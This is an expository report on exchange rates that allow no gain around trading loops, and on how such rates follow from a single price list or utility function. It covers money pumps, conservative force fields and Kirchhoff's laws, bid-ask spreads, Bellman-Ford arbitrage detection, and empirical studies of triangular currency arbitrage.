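# Path-Independent Exchange Rates and Utility as a Potential Function

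## Exchange rates, trading loops and potentials

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a trader receives for one unit of another. A good is anything that someone can trade or trade off, including apples and dollars but also hours of work or lives saved. A trader can make a loop of swaps that ends with the good it started with, and may then hold more of that good, less of it or the same amount. If no loop gains or loses anything, a single function assigns values from which all the exchange rates follow. Gravity has a potential energy for the same mathematical reason, and economists use a version of this mathematics when they describe a consumer as maximising utility. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the ends that people intend, use it to argue that a competent agent must trade off the things it wants at consistent rates.

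### Three currencies

Suppose that one euro buys 1.5 dollars, one dollar buys 10 pesos and one euro buys 15 pesos, and that anyone can trade in either direction at these rates without a fee. A traveller with 15 pesos buys 1 euro, changes it into 1.5 dollars, and changes those back into 15 pesos. The product of the three rates, 1/15, 1.5 and 10, is one. Making the trades in the opposite direction also ends at 15 pesos.

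Now the bank that deals in pesos and euros cuts its price for a euro from 15 pesos to 10, while the other two banks keep their rates. *The symmetry and simplicity of the laws of physics* (Maldacena, 2014) uses these rates in an essay that explains the forces of nature through imaginary countries joined by bridges, each with an independent bank. Ten pesos buy 1 euro, the euro buys 1.5 dollars, and the dollars buy 15 pesos. The product of the rates is 1/10 × 1.5 × 10 = 1.5, so the traveller gains 50% on every circuit, and ten circuits turn 10 pesos into about 577.

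In the opposite direction, the same rates turn 15 pesos into 10. A product below one therefore doesn't protect the banks, because the trader can go around the loop the other way, as Ellerman (1990) points out in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*. Fees change this, which matters for real currency markets. A sure gain from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

It is hard to say which of the three banks has the wrong rate, because at each one a traveller who crosses the bridge and comes straight back has exactly what they started with. The inconsistency is a property of the whole loop, and it does not depend on the units. If Argentina replaces 1,000 pesos with one austral, both of its exchange rates change by a factor of a thousand, but the traveller buys the currency once and sells it once, so the two factors cancel and Maldacena's circuit still gains 50%.

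A loop is a sequence of trades that returns to the good, or the holdings, it began with. The loop condition holds when the product of the rates around every loop equals one. Rates are path-independent when every sequence of trades from one good to another gives the same result. At the original rates, a euro buys 15 pesos whether it is traded directly or through dollars. After the bank's change, it buys 10 pesos directly but still buys 15 through dollars.

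A price list assigns each good a positive number so that every exchange rate is the ratio of two of these numbers. One price list for the original rates is 1 for the dollar, 1.5 for the euro and 0.1 for the peso, which makes a euro worth 1.5/0.1 = 15 pesos. After the change, no price list exists, because the two dollar rates still require a euro to be worth 15 pesos but the third bank pays 10.

### Utility functions and money pumps

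In this report, a value function is a single function from which exchange rates can be derived. The simplest example is a price list. Another example is a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the holdings or outcomes an agent prefers.

A utility function that only ranks options can use any numbers that preserve the order. If an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, then 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 900, 2 and −5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this an ordinal representation. A utility function that also measures strength of preference is much more constrained. Suppose the agent is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water. On the standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, coffee's number must then be exactly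 halfway between the other two, which rules out 900, 2 and −5. One can still move the zero and change the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Doubling every price leaves the exchange rates unchanged, but adding 1 to every price does not. The euro in the list above would then trade for 2.5/1.1, or about 2.3 pesos. Ellerman shows that when a chain of trades connects all the goods, any two price lists that give the same exchange rates differ only by a common factor.

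An agent whose preferences run in a circle is in the position of the banks in the currency example, which lose what the traveller gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She enters a shop with A, pays 10 cents to exchange it for C, another 10 to exchange C for B, and another 10 to get A back. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with.

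The example assumes that the collector would always pay some sum, however small, for the next swap, whatever she has paid already. It also assumes that she never looks ahead. If she knew the dealer's whole plan, she could take the first swap, refuse the second, and go home with a stamp she prefers to the one she brought. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether such cases can establish rules of rationality, addresses this gap with rearranged sequences of offers that exploit even an agent with foresight.

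### The hill and the whirlpool

The net climb between two points on a hillside, counting descents as negative, is the same by every route, so a walker who returns to the starting point has a net climb of zero. Because the route does not matter, a surveyor can pick any point, call its height zero, and define the height of every other point as the net climb from that point.

The physical version concerns work, which is force times distance. Math Insight's *An introduction to conservative vector fields* gives the example of carrying a heavy box up to a bedroom by either a gentle front staircase or a steep back one. The work against gravity is the same on both, and it would be the same if the carrier first took the box to the neighbour's house and up and down a tree.

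A force field assigns an arrow to every point, giving the direction and strength of the push there. The work the field does along a path is the sum, over many small steps, of the part of the push that lies along the direction of travel. The field is conservative if this total depends only on where the path starts and ends. It then has a potential, a function whose slopes give the arrows. Physicists usually add a minus sign, so that forces such as gravity point towards lower potential. One of Math Insight's examples is the field whose arrow at the point (x, y) is (x, y), so the arrows point away from the centre and grow longer with distance. Its potential is (x² + y²)/2, which equals 9 at (3, −3) and 10 at (2, 4), so the work from the first point to the second is 1 along any curve.

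In a whirlpool, the work done between two points depends on the route. The field whose arrow at (x, y) is (y, −x) circulates clockwise around the centre. On the straight line from (0, −4) to (0, 4), every arrow points sideways, so the field does no work. On the clockwise half-circle between the same points, the field pushes from behind throughout and does 16π, or about 50, units of work. On the anticlockwise half-circle, it does about −50 units. No single height for the end point fits all three routes, because it would have to be level with the start, 50 above it and 50 below it. A full clockwise circuit yields about 100 units and ends where it began, like a circuit of the three banks after the euro's price fell.

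According to lecture notes from Harvard's mathematics department, a device that produced such a field without a supply of energy would be a perpetual motion machine. Experiments on static forces have found only fields that have a potential. A real whirlpool keeps turning because something else supplies the energy. In the currency story, the banks similarly supply the money that travellers gain by going around a loop. If more travellers cross a bridge one way than the other, the bank there runs out of one currency, and Maldacena points out that a real bank would then adjust its rate.

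Preferences can be described in the same way. In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) treat each point as a possible state of the world and draw an arrow in the direction the agent would like to move, with longer arrows for stronger preferences. In their example, a buyer named Alice prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. When the cars are plotted by weight and sportiness, the arrows between them form a ring. If every move to a preferred car were a move uphill, Alice could go around the ring and return to the same car at a different height, which is impossible.

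### The claim for fixed rates and for changing rates

The simpler version of the claim concerns fixed rates, which stay the same however much anyone trades and whatever the trader holds. Write r(i→j) for the number of units of good j that one unit of good i buys. Ellerman states that three conditions are equivalent:

- There is a price list p with r(i→j) = p(i)/p(j) for every available trade.
- The rates are path-independent.
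- The product of the rates around every loop is one.

He compares them to the standard calculus theorem that a field has a potential if and only if its work is path-independent, or equivalently, if its work around every closed path is zero. The only difference in form is that exchange rates multiply along a path while work adds, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

Ellerman (1995), in *Finding the Markets in the Math*, traces the result to the economist Augustin Cournot in 1838 and, for electrical circuits, to Gustav Kirchhoff in 1847. In Kirchhoff's version, the voltages around every closed circuit sum to zero if and only if each junction has an electrical potential and each voltage is the difference between two of these potentials. *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (1994) reaches the same result from purchasing power parity, the theory that exchange rates reflect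 the ratio of price levels in two countries. Rates built as such ratios clearly allow no profit from trading around a loop. The next section proves the less obvious converse, that any rates allowing no such profit are ratios of this kind.

A bank can post fixed exchange rates, but the rate at which a person is willing to trade usually depends on what they have. Someone with eight bananas and two apples will usually give up more bananas for another apple than someone with four of each. An agent's trade-off rate is the exchange rate at which it is just willing to swap a little of one good for another, given what it holds (economists call this the marginal rate of substitution). A fixed price list can't represent how this rate changes with the agent's holdings, but a utility function may. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of apples times the number of bananas. With two apples and eight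 bananas, its marginal utility is 8 per apple and 2 per banana, so its trade-off rate is four bananas per apple. With four of each, the rate is one banana per apple.

When an agent's trade-off rates vary gradually and it never counts an extra unit of a good as a loss, a utility function whose slopes reproduce those rates exists if and only if no loop of small trades is an improvement for the agent at every step. Hosoya (2024) proves this in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*. The loop must return to the same holdings, not just the same good. Jean Ville introduced the condition in 1946. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, showed that it is equivalent to a more technical symmetry condition that economists already used to construct utility functions. They preferred Ville's form because its meaning for behaviour is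 clear. A consumer who violates it resembles one whom Paul Samuelson described in 1950 as "easily cheated", who is indifferent to each of three swaps but ends up with proportionally less of every good.

Trade-off rates differ from a force field because they fix only the ratios between the values of the goods, whereas a force has a definite strength. If the agent from the apple and banana example measures all its values in apples, an apple is always worth 1, and a banana is worth the number of apples held divided by the number of bananas held. Suppose the agent starts with one of each, gains an apple, gains a banana, loses an apple and loses a banana. The apple values of these changes, added up as the holdings shift, total about 1 + 1.39 − 1 − 0.69, or 0.7, although the agent is back where it started. These values therefore don't form a conservative force field. The agent still has a utility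 function and nobody can pump it, because the 0.7 comes from using a unit whose own worth changes along the way. The claim requires that some positive factor, which may differ from point to point, turns the agent's values into the slopes of one function. That function only ranks holdings, so squaring the product of apples and bananas, for instance, changes the slopes but not the trade-off rates.

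With two goods, the condition holds automatically, according to Hosoya, if the agent never counts more of either good as a loss. Its arrows can then never point down or to the left, so they cannot form a ring. Alice's arrows formed one because she sometimes wanted a lighter or less sporty car. With three or more goods, rates that satisfy the condition are rare, and an arbitrarily small change to them can break it.

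## Why fixed rates with no gain around any loop come from one list of prices

The proof that fixed exchange rates with no gain around any loop come from a price list needs only multiplication and division. In a connected market, where some chain of trades links every good to every other, the existence of a price list, path-independence and the loop condition are equivalent. Ellerman calls this result the Cournot-Kirchhoff theorem.

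The theorem assumes that traders can reverse every trade at the reciprocal rate. If one apple trades for two eggs, then one egg trades for half an apple. In symbols, r(j→i) = 1/r(i→j).

### The proof

Suppose first that a price list exists, and that a trader exchanges good i for good j through goods a and b. The product of the rates is p(i)/p(a) × p(a)/p(b) × p(b)/p(j). The prices of a and b cancel, which leaves p(i)/p(j). The intermediate prices cancel on any other route too, so a price list makes the rates path-independent.

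Path-independence in turn implies the loop condition. A loop that starts and ends at good i is one path from i to i, and keeping the good is another. Keeping one unit leaves you with one unit, so trading it around the loop must too.

Getting from the loop condition to a price list is harder, because the market posts only rates and we have to derive the prices from them. We start by choosing a set of trades that connects all the goods without forming a loop, which mathematicians call a spanning tree. Every connected market has one. If the market contains a loop, we can delete one of its trades and the market stays connected, because the rest of the loop still links the two goods in that trade. We can repeat this until no loops remain.

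1. Pick any good and set its price at 1.
2. Work outward along the tree. When a trade links a new good i to a good j that already has a price, set p(i) = r(i→j) × p(j). The tree has only one route to each good, so no good gets two different prices.
3. Take any trade outside the tree, between goods i and j. The tree has one route from j back to i, and the product of the rates along it is p(j)/p(i). This route and the trade together make a loop, so the loop condition gives r(i→j) × p(j)/p(i) = 1.
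4. Rearranging gives r(i→j) = p(i)/p(j), so the trade outside the tree also follows the price list.

### An example with four goods

In a hypothetical market for eggs, apples, loaves and cheeses, an apple trades for 2 eggs. A loaf trades for 3 apples or 6 eggs. A cheese trades for 2 loaves, 6 apples or 12 eggs.

One spanning tree runs from eggs to apples to loaves to cheeses. If an egg's price is 1, an apple's is 2, a loaf's is 3 × 2 = 6 and a cheese's is 2 × 6 = 12. The three trades outside the tree agree with these prices, which imply that a loaf buys 6/1 = 6 eggs, a cheese buys 12/2 = 6 apples, and a cheese buys 12/1 = 12 eggs.

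Now suppose the egg seller gives 13.2 eggs for a cheese, 10% more than before, while the other five rates stay the same. One cheese buys 13.2 eggs, which buy 6.6 apples, which buy 2.2 loaves, which buy 1.1 cheeses. The trader gains 10% on each circuit and has about 2.59 cheeses after ten.

No price list fits these rates, because the trades through apples and loaves still require a cheese to be worth 12 eggs. Raising the price of a cheese to 13.2 would match the egg seller's new rate, but then two other rates would be wrong. A cheese should buy 2.2 loaves or 6.6 apples at that price, and it buys only 2 loaves or 6 apples.

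The market has seven loops, counting each once regardless of direction or starting point: four with three goods and three with all four. The four loops that include the trade between cheeses and eggs now gain 10% in one direction, while the rates around the other three still multiply to one. The currency example with three banks had only one loop, so any of its rates could have been the wrong one. Here, if only one rate is wrong, it must be the one between cheeses and eggs, since no other trade belongs to all four of the gaining loops. But more than one rate could be wrong, because the same gains would appear if 13.2 eggs were the right price for a cheese and the sellers of apples and loaves both offered too little for it.

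### Logarithms, voltages and Cournot's line

Taking logarithms turns r(i→j) = p(i)/p(j) into ln r(i→j) = ln p(i) − ln p(j), and the loop condition then requires the log rates around every loop to sum to zero. In the example, the logarithms of the original prices are 0 for an egg, 0.69 for an apple, 1.79 for a loaf and 2.48 for a cheese. The egg seller's generosity adds about 0.095 to the sum around the loop. Ten circuits add about 0.95, and taking the exponential gives the trader's factor of about 2.59.

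In this form, the loop condition matches Kirchhoff's voltage law. Goods correspond to junctions in a circuit, and trades correspond to wires. The logarithm of a good's price corresponds to the potential at its junction, and the logarithm of a rate corresponds to the voltage between two junctions. Setting one price to 1 is like grounding a junction, which sets its potential to zero.

Ellerman dates the voltage law to 1847, but Kirby, Mallion and colleagues (2016), in *What Kirchhoff Actually did Concerning Spanning Trees in Electrical Networks*, trace it to Kirchhoff's 1845 paper. His 1847 paper dealt instead with how many loops one needs to consider.

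Cournot had already used logarithms for exchange rates in 1838, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He supposed that every country counted its money in grams of fine silver, so that an exchange rate measured what silver payable in one city was worth in another. If sending money directly from one city to another cost more than sending it through a third, anyone with money to send would use the third. The direct rate must therefore equal the product of the two rates through the third city. When this equality fails, Cournot wrote, "banking transactions continually tend to reestablish it".

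Cournot then pictured the cities as points, with the logarithm of the exchange rate as the distance between each pair. His rule makes these distances add up, so all the points must lie on one straight line. Each city's position on that line is the logarithm of its price, so the positions together give a price list. He also observed that the rates between one city and all the others determine every remaining rate, so a system of r cities has only r − 1 independent rates.

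The loop condition can't explain those r − 1 rates. Cournot derived them from the debts between cities, by requiring each city's debts to the others to be worth as much there as the others' debts to it. If Paris owes London 110 kilograms of silver a year and London owes Paris 100, the debts balance when silver payable in London is worth 10% more in Paris than silver payable at home. If a third city, Amsterdam, owes each of them 100 kilograms and is owed 100 by each, Cournot's formula gives a premium of only 6.7%, because some of the imbalance now passes through Amsterdam. He concluded that connections between cities reduce the variation in their exchange rates. The calculation assumes that shipping silver would cost more than the premium, since otherwise merchants would send the metal itself. *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* extends the idea to any network of countries and gives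 an explicit formula for each currency's potential in terms of the cash flows between countries.

### How many loops to check

The proof used the loop condition only once for each trade outside the tree, on the loop that trade forms with the tree, so checking those loops is enough. A tree that connects n goods has n − 1 trades, because the first good needs none and each additional good needs one. A connected market with t trades therefore has t − n + 1 trades outside the tree, and the same number of loops to check.

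Kirchhoff derived this number for wires and junctions in *On the Solution of the Equations Obtained from the Investigation* (1847). He also showed that none of the checks is redundant. Each chosen loop contains a wire that no other chosen loop contains, and in a market, changing the rate of the corresponding trade would make only that loop's check fail. Every other loop is a combination of the chosen ones. When two loops run through the same trade in opposite directions, combining them cancels that trade's two rates and leaves a larger loop.

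If all n goods trade with each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 trades, and subtracting the n − 1 in the tree leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 loops to check. For ten goods, that is 45 − 9 = 36 loops out of 556,014, not counting those that visit a good twice.

With currencies, a convenient tree consists of the trades between the dollar and every other currency. Each loop to check is then a triangle of the dollar and two other currencies. These triangles are enough, as the loop from euros to yen to pesos and back to euros shows. The product of its rates equals the product of the rates around three dollar triangles: euros to yen to dollars, yen to pesos to dollars, and pesos to euros to dollars, each returning to its start. Every dollar rate appears once in each direction and cancels. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* (2019) uses this property in a study of currency data, where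 checking triangles rules out gains around longer loops because every pair of currencies trades. Cournot could state his rule for three cities at a time for the same reason.

Checking triangles is not enough when some pairs of goods don't trade. If ten goods form a ring in which each trades only with its two neighbours, the market has no triangles, but a trader can still gain by going around the whole ring. There is one loop to check, since 10 trading pairs − 10 goods + 1 = 1.

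Palasek (2014), in *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network*, studies markets with such gaps. His proof starts with a spanning tree and adds the other trades one at a time. Each added trade brings one new rate and one new equation that determines it, so only n − 1 rates can be chosen freely, however many trades the market has. In one of his examples, China's largest banks banned activities related to Bitcoin trading, which removed the direct trade between Bitcoin and the yuan. If both still trade against the dollar, the price list still implies a rate between them, and any bank that reopened the trade at a different rate would create a gaining loop.

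### What the rates leave undetermined

If two price lists, p and q, give the same rates in a connected market, they can differ only by a common factor. For every trade between i and j, p(i)/p(j) = q(i)/q(j), and so p(i)/q(i) = p(j)/q(j). The ratio of the two lists is therefore the same for any two goods that trade directly, and because chains of trades connect all the goods, it is the same for every good. Choosing a different tree in the theorem's proof, or a different good to have a price of 1, can change only this factor.

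Markets with no trades between them have separate constants. Suppose copper and tin trade only with each other, and a bar of tin buys three bars of copper. Copper and tin could then be priced at 1 and 3, or at 50 and 150, whatever the prices of eggs and cheeses. The rates don't determine how many eggs a bar of copper buys. The first trade between food and metal would link the two scales at whatever rate the traders chose, and it couldn't create a loop with a gain. A second trade between them would complete a loop, so its rate would have to agree with the first.

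Devorsetz and Herlihy (2026), in *Defensive Rebalancing in Networks of Automated Market Makers*, prove a version of the theorem for networks of programs that trade digital tokens by formula. If no sequence of trades yields a sure gain, one set of token values reproduces the current price in every program. Their proof likewise gives each separate part of the network its own unit of value.

Ellerman finds the same structure in thermodynamics. An ideal reversible heat engine, run backwards, takes heat from a cold reservoir and delivers a larger amount to a hot one, with work making up the difference. The ratio of the heat taken to the heat delivered acts as an exchange rate between the reservoirs, and when engines run in series these ratios multiply. If two routes between the same reservoirs had different ratios, combining them could move heat from cold to hot without any net work, which the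 second law of thermodynamics forbids. The ratios are therefore path-independent, so the theorem gives each reservoir a number, and every engine's ratio is the quotient of the numbers for its two reservoirs. These numbers are absolute temperatures. They are determined only up to a common factor, which corresponds to the size of the degree. This is why temperatures in kelvins and in degrees Rankine, two scales that both start at absolute zero, differ by a factor of 1.8. Ellerman's main application is to optimisation, where he interprets Lagrange multipliers as prices.

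### When the only price list is all zeros

Ellerman remarks that when the loop condition fails, the only list of prices compatible with the rates is one in which every price is zero. The definition of a price list used so far excludes this list because it requires positive prices. He relaxes the definition by writing each trade as p(i) = r(i→j) × p(j), so that a trader gives up and receives equal value. Zero prices satisfy this equation whatever the rate.

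With the generous egg seller, prices of zero are the only solution. The trades through loaves and apples make an egg worth one twelfth of a cheese, but the egg seller's rate makes a cheese worth 13.2 eggs, or 13.2/12 = 1.1 cheeses. The price of a cheese must then equal 1.1 times itself, so it must be zero, and so must the price of every good that a chain of trades connects to cheese.

A trader can borrow ten cheeses, go around the loop, return ten and keep one without paying anything. By repeating this and trading the extra cheeses, the trader can get any quantity of any good. Ellerman describes this as "getting something for nothing", and a good that anyone can have for nothing has a price of zero. At the original rates, a trader could only exchange things of equal total value, such as a cheese and a loaf for nine apples.

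The result follows from treating the rates as permanent, and does not mean that the people in the market consider cheese worthless. A real egg seller would run out of eggs or change the rate. Instead of requiring an exact fit, one can also look for the positive prices that come closest to the posted rates, for instance by least squares.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the same rate for every quantity, including fractions of a unit. If goods can't be divided, a small inconsistency may be impossible to exploit. Suppose the egg seller offered 12.6 eggs for a cheese but everyone traded only whole goods. A trader with one cheese would get 12 eggs, exchange them for 6 apples, then 2 loaves, and end up with one cheese again. In large trades, the rate often changes with the quantity, and a single price list can't describe that.

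The argument also requires trading to be free, because trading costs can make every loop unprofitable even when the rates don't come from one price list. Suppose every trade in the example costs 4% of what the trader receives. The shortest gaining loops have three trades, and even on these the 10% gain becomes a loss of about 3%. No loop is now profitable, but the posted rates are as inconsistent as before.

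The remaining assumption is that every trade can be reversed at the reciprocal rate. A bank that sells euros for more than it pays for them breaks this assumption. *Non-conservative optimal transport* (2025) proves that a market with such one-way rates still has a consistent set of prices exactly when no loop of trades yields a gain. In that case, the ratios of these prices limit the rates but no longer have to equal them.

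## Currency markets with separate buying and selling prices

Currency dealers quote two prices, a lower one at which they buy and a higher one at which they sell. The gap is called the spread. If a dealer quotes 1.4085/1.4086 dollars for a euro, a trader receives 1.4085 dollars for each euro sold and pays 1.4086 for each euro bought. A trader who changes euros into dollars and straight back ends up with slightly fewer euros, so these quotes can't satisfy the loop condition. They can still satisfy the one-way loop condition, under which the product of the rates around every loop is at most one, so trading around a loop can lose money but never make it.

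### Euros, dollars and yen

Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, give an example with typical rates from 2005. A euro sells for 1.2065 dollars, a dollar sells for 115.72 yen, and a euro costs 139.60 yen. If there were no spreads, anyone could trade in either direction at these rates. A trader could then change 1 million euros into 1,206,500 dollars, the dollars into 139,616,180 yen, and the yen into 1,000,116 euros, gaining 116 euros, or about 1.16 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

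Each of the three trades moves a rate in the direction that shrinks the gain. Selling euros for dollars lowers the euro's price in dollars, selling dollars for yen lowers the dollar's price in yen, and buying euros with yen raises the euro's price in yen. If only the last rate moved, the gain would disappear when a euro cost 139.6162 yen. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Arbitrage and Spot Exchange Rates* describes the same process between two cities. If a dollar costs £0.50 in New York and £0.55 in London, traders buy dollars in New York and sell them in London, which raises the New York price and lowers the London price until the two are equal.

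Now suppose that the three rates are only the midpoints of what dealers quote, and that the actual prices are slightly to either side:

| | Dealers buy at | Dealers sell at |
|---|---|---|
| Euro, in dollars | 1.2064 | 1.2066 |
| Dollar, in yen | 115.71 | 115.73 |
| Euro, in yen | 139.59 | 139.61 |

Trading 1 million euros for dollars, then yen, then euros again now leaves the trader with 999,875 euros. Trading in the opposite direction leaves 999,643. As with the 4% trading costs in the market for eggs and cheeses, the exchange rates are still inconsistent, but nobody can profit from the inconsistency.

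### Prices that fit a market with spreads

In the earlier notation, a spread makes r(j→i) less than 1/r(i→j), so no price list can reproduce both rates. A price list can still fit the market in a weaker sense if r(i→j) ≤ p(i)/p(j) for every available trade. This means that traders never receive more than they give up, valued at the listed prices.

Such a price list exists exactly when the one-way loop condition holds. *Non-conservative optimal transport* proves this for markets in which chains of trades connect all the goods. The condition must hold if a price list fits, because then no trade increases the value of what the trader holds, and a loop of trades can't end with more of the original currency.

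For the other half, let B(j) be the most units of currency j that one unit of a chosen starting currency can buy by any route. If no loop of trades makes a profit, removing a loop from a route never reduces the final amount. We therefore need to consider only routes that visit each currency at most once. There are finitely many of these, so one of them must achieve the maximum B(j).

Let p(j) = 1/B(j). Taking the best route to currency i and then trading i for j yields B(i) × r(i→j). The best route to j yields at least as much, so B(j) ≥ B(i) × r(i→j). Dividing by B(i) gives r(i→j) ≤ B(j)/B(i) = p(i)/p(j), which is the condition for a price list that fits.

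*Non-conservative optimal transport* treats this as a shortest-path problem. Each trade has length −ln r(i→j), so lengths add along a route and a better rate means a shorter trade. The best route to a currency is then the shortest one, and its length is the logarithm of that currency's price. A loop of trades that makes a profit has negative length. If the market contained such a loop, a trader could shorten any route without limit by going around it repeatedly, so no shortest route would exist.

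In the example, suppose the starting currency is the yen. The cheapest way to get euros is to buy them directly at 139.61 yen each. Dollars are slightly cheaper through euros, at 139.61/1.2064 = 115.7245 yen, than at the direct price of 115.73. The resulting price list is 1 for the yen, 115.7245 for the dollar and 139.61 for the euro. Starting from a different currency gives a different list:

| Starting currency | Dollar's price in yen | Euro's price in yen |
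|---|---|---|
| Yen | 115.7245 | 139.61 |
| Dollar | 115.71 | 139.61 |
| Euro | 115.71 | 139.5925 |

On a graph with the dollar's price on one axis and the euro's on the other, these lists are the corners of a small triangle. A price list fits the quotes if and only if it lies in the triangle. Without spreads, the rates would determine all the relative prices exactly.

The midpoints, 115.72 and 139.60, fall just outside the triangle because they value a euro at about 1.20636 dollars, while a dealer is paying 1.2064. Midpoints always fit when every currency trades only against one common currency, because no other rates can contradict them, but they may not fit when the other currencies also trade with each other. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* notes that traders widely accept midpoints as fair rates despite this problem. It proposes choosing rates between the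 buying and selling prices that make the inconsistencies around all triangles of currencies as small as possible.

### Finding a profitable loop

When buying and selling prices differ, each loop counts once in each direction, so ten currencies that all trade with each other form more than a million loops of three or more trades. Checking only the 36 triangles that include the dollar is no longer enough, because the buying and selling rates for the dollar don't cancel.

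Suppose that currencies A, B, C and D trade around a ring at one for one, except that one unit of D buys 1.01 units of A and one unit of A buys 0.99 units of D. A and C also trade with each other, as do B and D, but one unit of either currency buys only 0.95 units of the other. Every triangle includes one of these trades and loses at least 4%, but the loop from A to B to C to D and back to A gains 1%.

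*Non-conservative optimal transport* recommends the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to check whether a market has a profitable loop. The algorithm starts with one unit of a chosen currency. For every other currency, it records the largest amount found so far and the currency that was traded for it in the last step. In each round, it checks every available trade and updates a record whenever a trade gives more.

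After k rounds, the records are at least as good as the best route with up to k trades. In a market of n currencies, a route that visits no currency twice has at most n − 1 trades. If no loop is profitable, the records therefore stop improving by the end of round n − 1. An improvement in round n means there is a profitable loop. *Introduction to graph theory and basic algorithms* (2023) explains how to find it by following the recorded currencies backwards. For ten currencies with 90 one-way trades between them, ten rounds take 900 comparisons.

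Take the three rates from Fenn and colleagues' example as prices at which a trader can actually deal, and suppose that dealers buy euros at 139.58 yen. Starting with one euro, and using only amounts from the previous round, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. One euro buys 1.2065 dollars or 139.58 yen.
2. The 1.2065 dollars buy 139.6162 yen, which replaces the earlier record for yen.
3. The 139.6162 yen buy 1.000116 euros, which is more than the original euro.

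The market has three currencies, so an improvement in the third round means that some loop of trades yields a gain. The euros came from yen, the yen from dollars and the dollars from euros, so the loop runs from euros to dollars to yen and back to euros.

### How often traders can profit

Fenn and colleagues looked for such loops in second-by-second prices from the bank HSBC for the weekdays between 2 and 27 October 2005. They examined one triangle of euros, dollars and yen and another of euros, dollars and Swiss francs, in both directions. The prices were executable, so a trader could have dealt at them. Earlier studies had used indicative quotes, which only approximate market prices.

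The product of the rates was usually between 0.9999 and 1. It exceeded 1 on 10,018 occasions in the franc triangle. For the yen triangle, the paper gives two different counts, 11,367 and 17,314. About 60% of these arbitrage opportunities lasted a second or less, and 95% no more than five seconds. About 90% were worth less than one basis point, or $100 on a $1 million trade.

Judging by the counts and average durations, a gain was available in the franc triangle for little more than 1% of the time. In *Triangular arbitrage as an interaction among foreign exchange rates*, Aiba, Hatano and colleagues had found opportunities about 6.4% of the time in 1999 quotes for the yen, dollar and euro, some lasting up to about 1,000 seconds. Fenn and colleagues attribute such long durations to the use of indicative quotes. Faster trading may explain part of the difference, because opportunities in Fenn's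 data became rarer and shorter between 2003 and 2005. In comparable weeks of those two years, the number in the yen triangle fell from 4,220 to 2,963, while the share lasting no more than a second rose from 40% to 62%.

Arbitrage opportunities were most common in the early afternoon, London time, when trading was heavy. Spreads were narrower then and prices moved more often, so the three rates were inconsistent more frequently, but other traders also eliminated the inconsistencies faster. Late at night, opportunities were rarer and lasted longer.

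A gain implied by quoted prices is hard to collect. In the example above, 10 million euros would earn 1,159 euros only if dealers would trade the full amount at all three prices. A larger problem is that one of the prices may change before the trader's order arrives. A trader who has completed only two of the three trades is then left with an unwanted currency, and selling it typically costs 1.5 to 2 basis points, more than most of the gains. Fenn and colleagues estimate that if each failure costs 1.5 basis points, a trader in the yen triangle must complete about 80% of attempts to break even.

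They also simulated a trader who put 1 million euros into every opportunity in the yen triangle. Completing all of them would have earned just under 400,000 euros in four weeks, before about 102,000 euros in fees. If the trader completed all the longer opportunities but only 80% of those lasting less than a second, the profit fell to about 100,000 euros, which would not have covered the fees. Even an 80% completion rate is unrealistic when many traders compete for the same prices.

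*Periodic Sequences of Arbitrage* (Cross, Kozyakin and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2007 study by Marshall and co-authors that found larger profits, averaging 2.8 to 3.0 basis points after spreads and fees. That study also used binding quotes, taken from an electronic trading platform. Fenn and colleagues' formula implies that, with gains of that size, a trader could break even by completing only about 35% of arbitrage attempts. The Fenn and Marshall studies therefore disagree about whether arbitrage paid, although both found only tiny inconsistencies.

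*Constrained Liquidity Provision in Currency Markets* (Huang, Ranaldo and colleagues, 2022) uses newer data on more currencies, covering 15 triangles between November 2011 and September 2020. The midpoints' deviation from the loop condition was about a tenth of the cost of trading around the triangle. Both rose when the large dealer banks had more debt, riskier positions or higher funding costs. The inconsistencies were usually well within the spreads, but because the quotes were indicative, the data can't show how often a trader could have made a sure gain. The literature review in *Ethereum as a Relative Asset-Pricing Problem Across Numeraires* (2026) still cites Fenn and colleagues' finding that opportunities in ordinary currencies are small and brief.

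Fees have a similar effect in cryptocurrency markets. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) describes an earlier study of Bitcoin, Litecoin and the US dollar on the exchange Binance. Most of the apparent opportunities during one week were unprofitable after fees, and a trader paying the lowest fees would have earned $170.76 in total.

Ji, Jian and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Signals on Simplicial Complexes*, analysed daily rates between nine currencies from July 2018 to July 2023. They split the logarithms of the rates into a part that comes from one number per currency and a circular part, which no such numbers can reproduce. Their data had one rate per pair, with no separate buying and selling prices. They assumed that the absence of arbitrage would make the circular part almost zero but reported no measurement of it, so the study doesn't test whether arbitrage was possible.

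A single number per currency can reveal a lot. The curves for the US dollar, the Hong Kong dollar and the United Arab Emirates dirham were almost identical, as expected, because the other two are pegged to the US dollar. The pound's curve fluctuated sharply in September and October 2022, during Liz Truss's brief time as British prime minister. The researchers had hidden a random third of the rates each day, and patterns linked to major events were still visible when they hid two thirds.

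### Corrections that never settle

In a market with three currencies and no spreads, correcting any one of the three rates is enough to remove an arbitrage opportunity. With four currencies, each rate belongs to two triangles, so a correction that removes arbitrage from one triangle can create it in the other.

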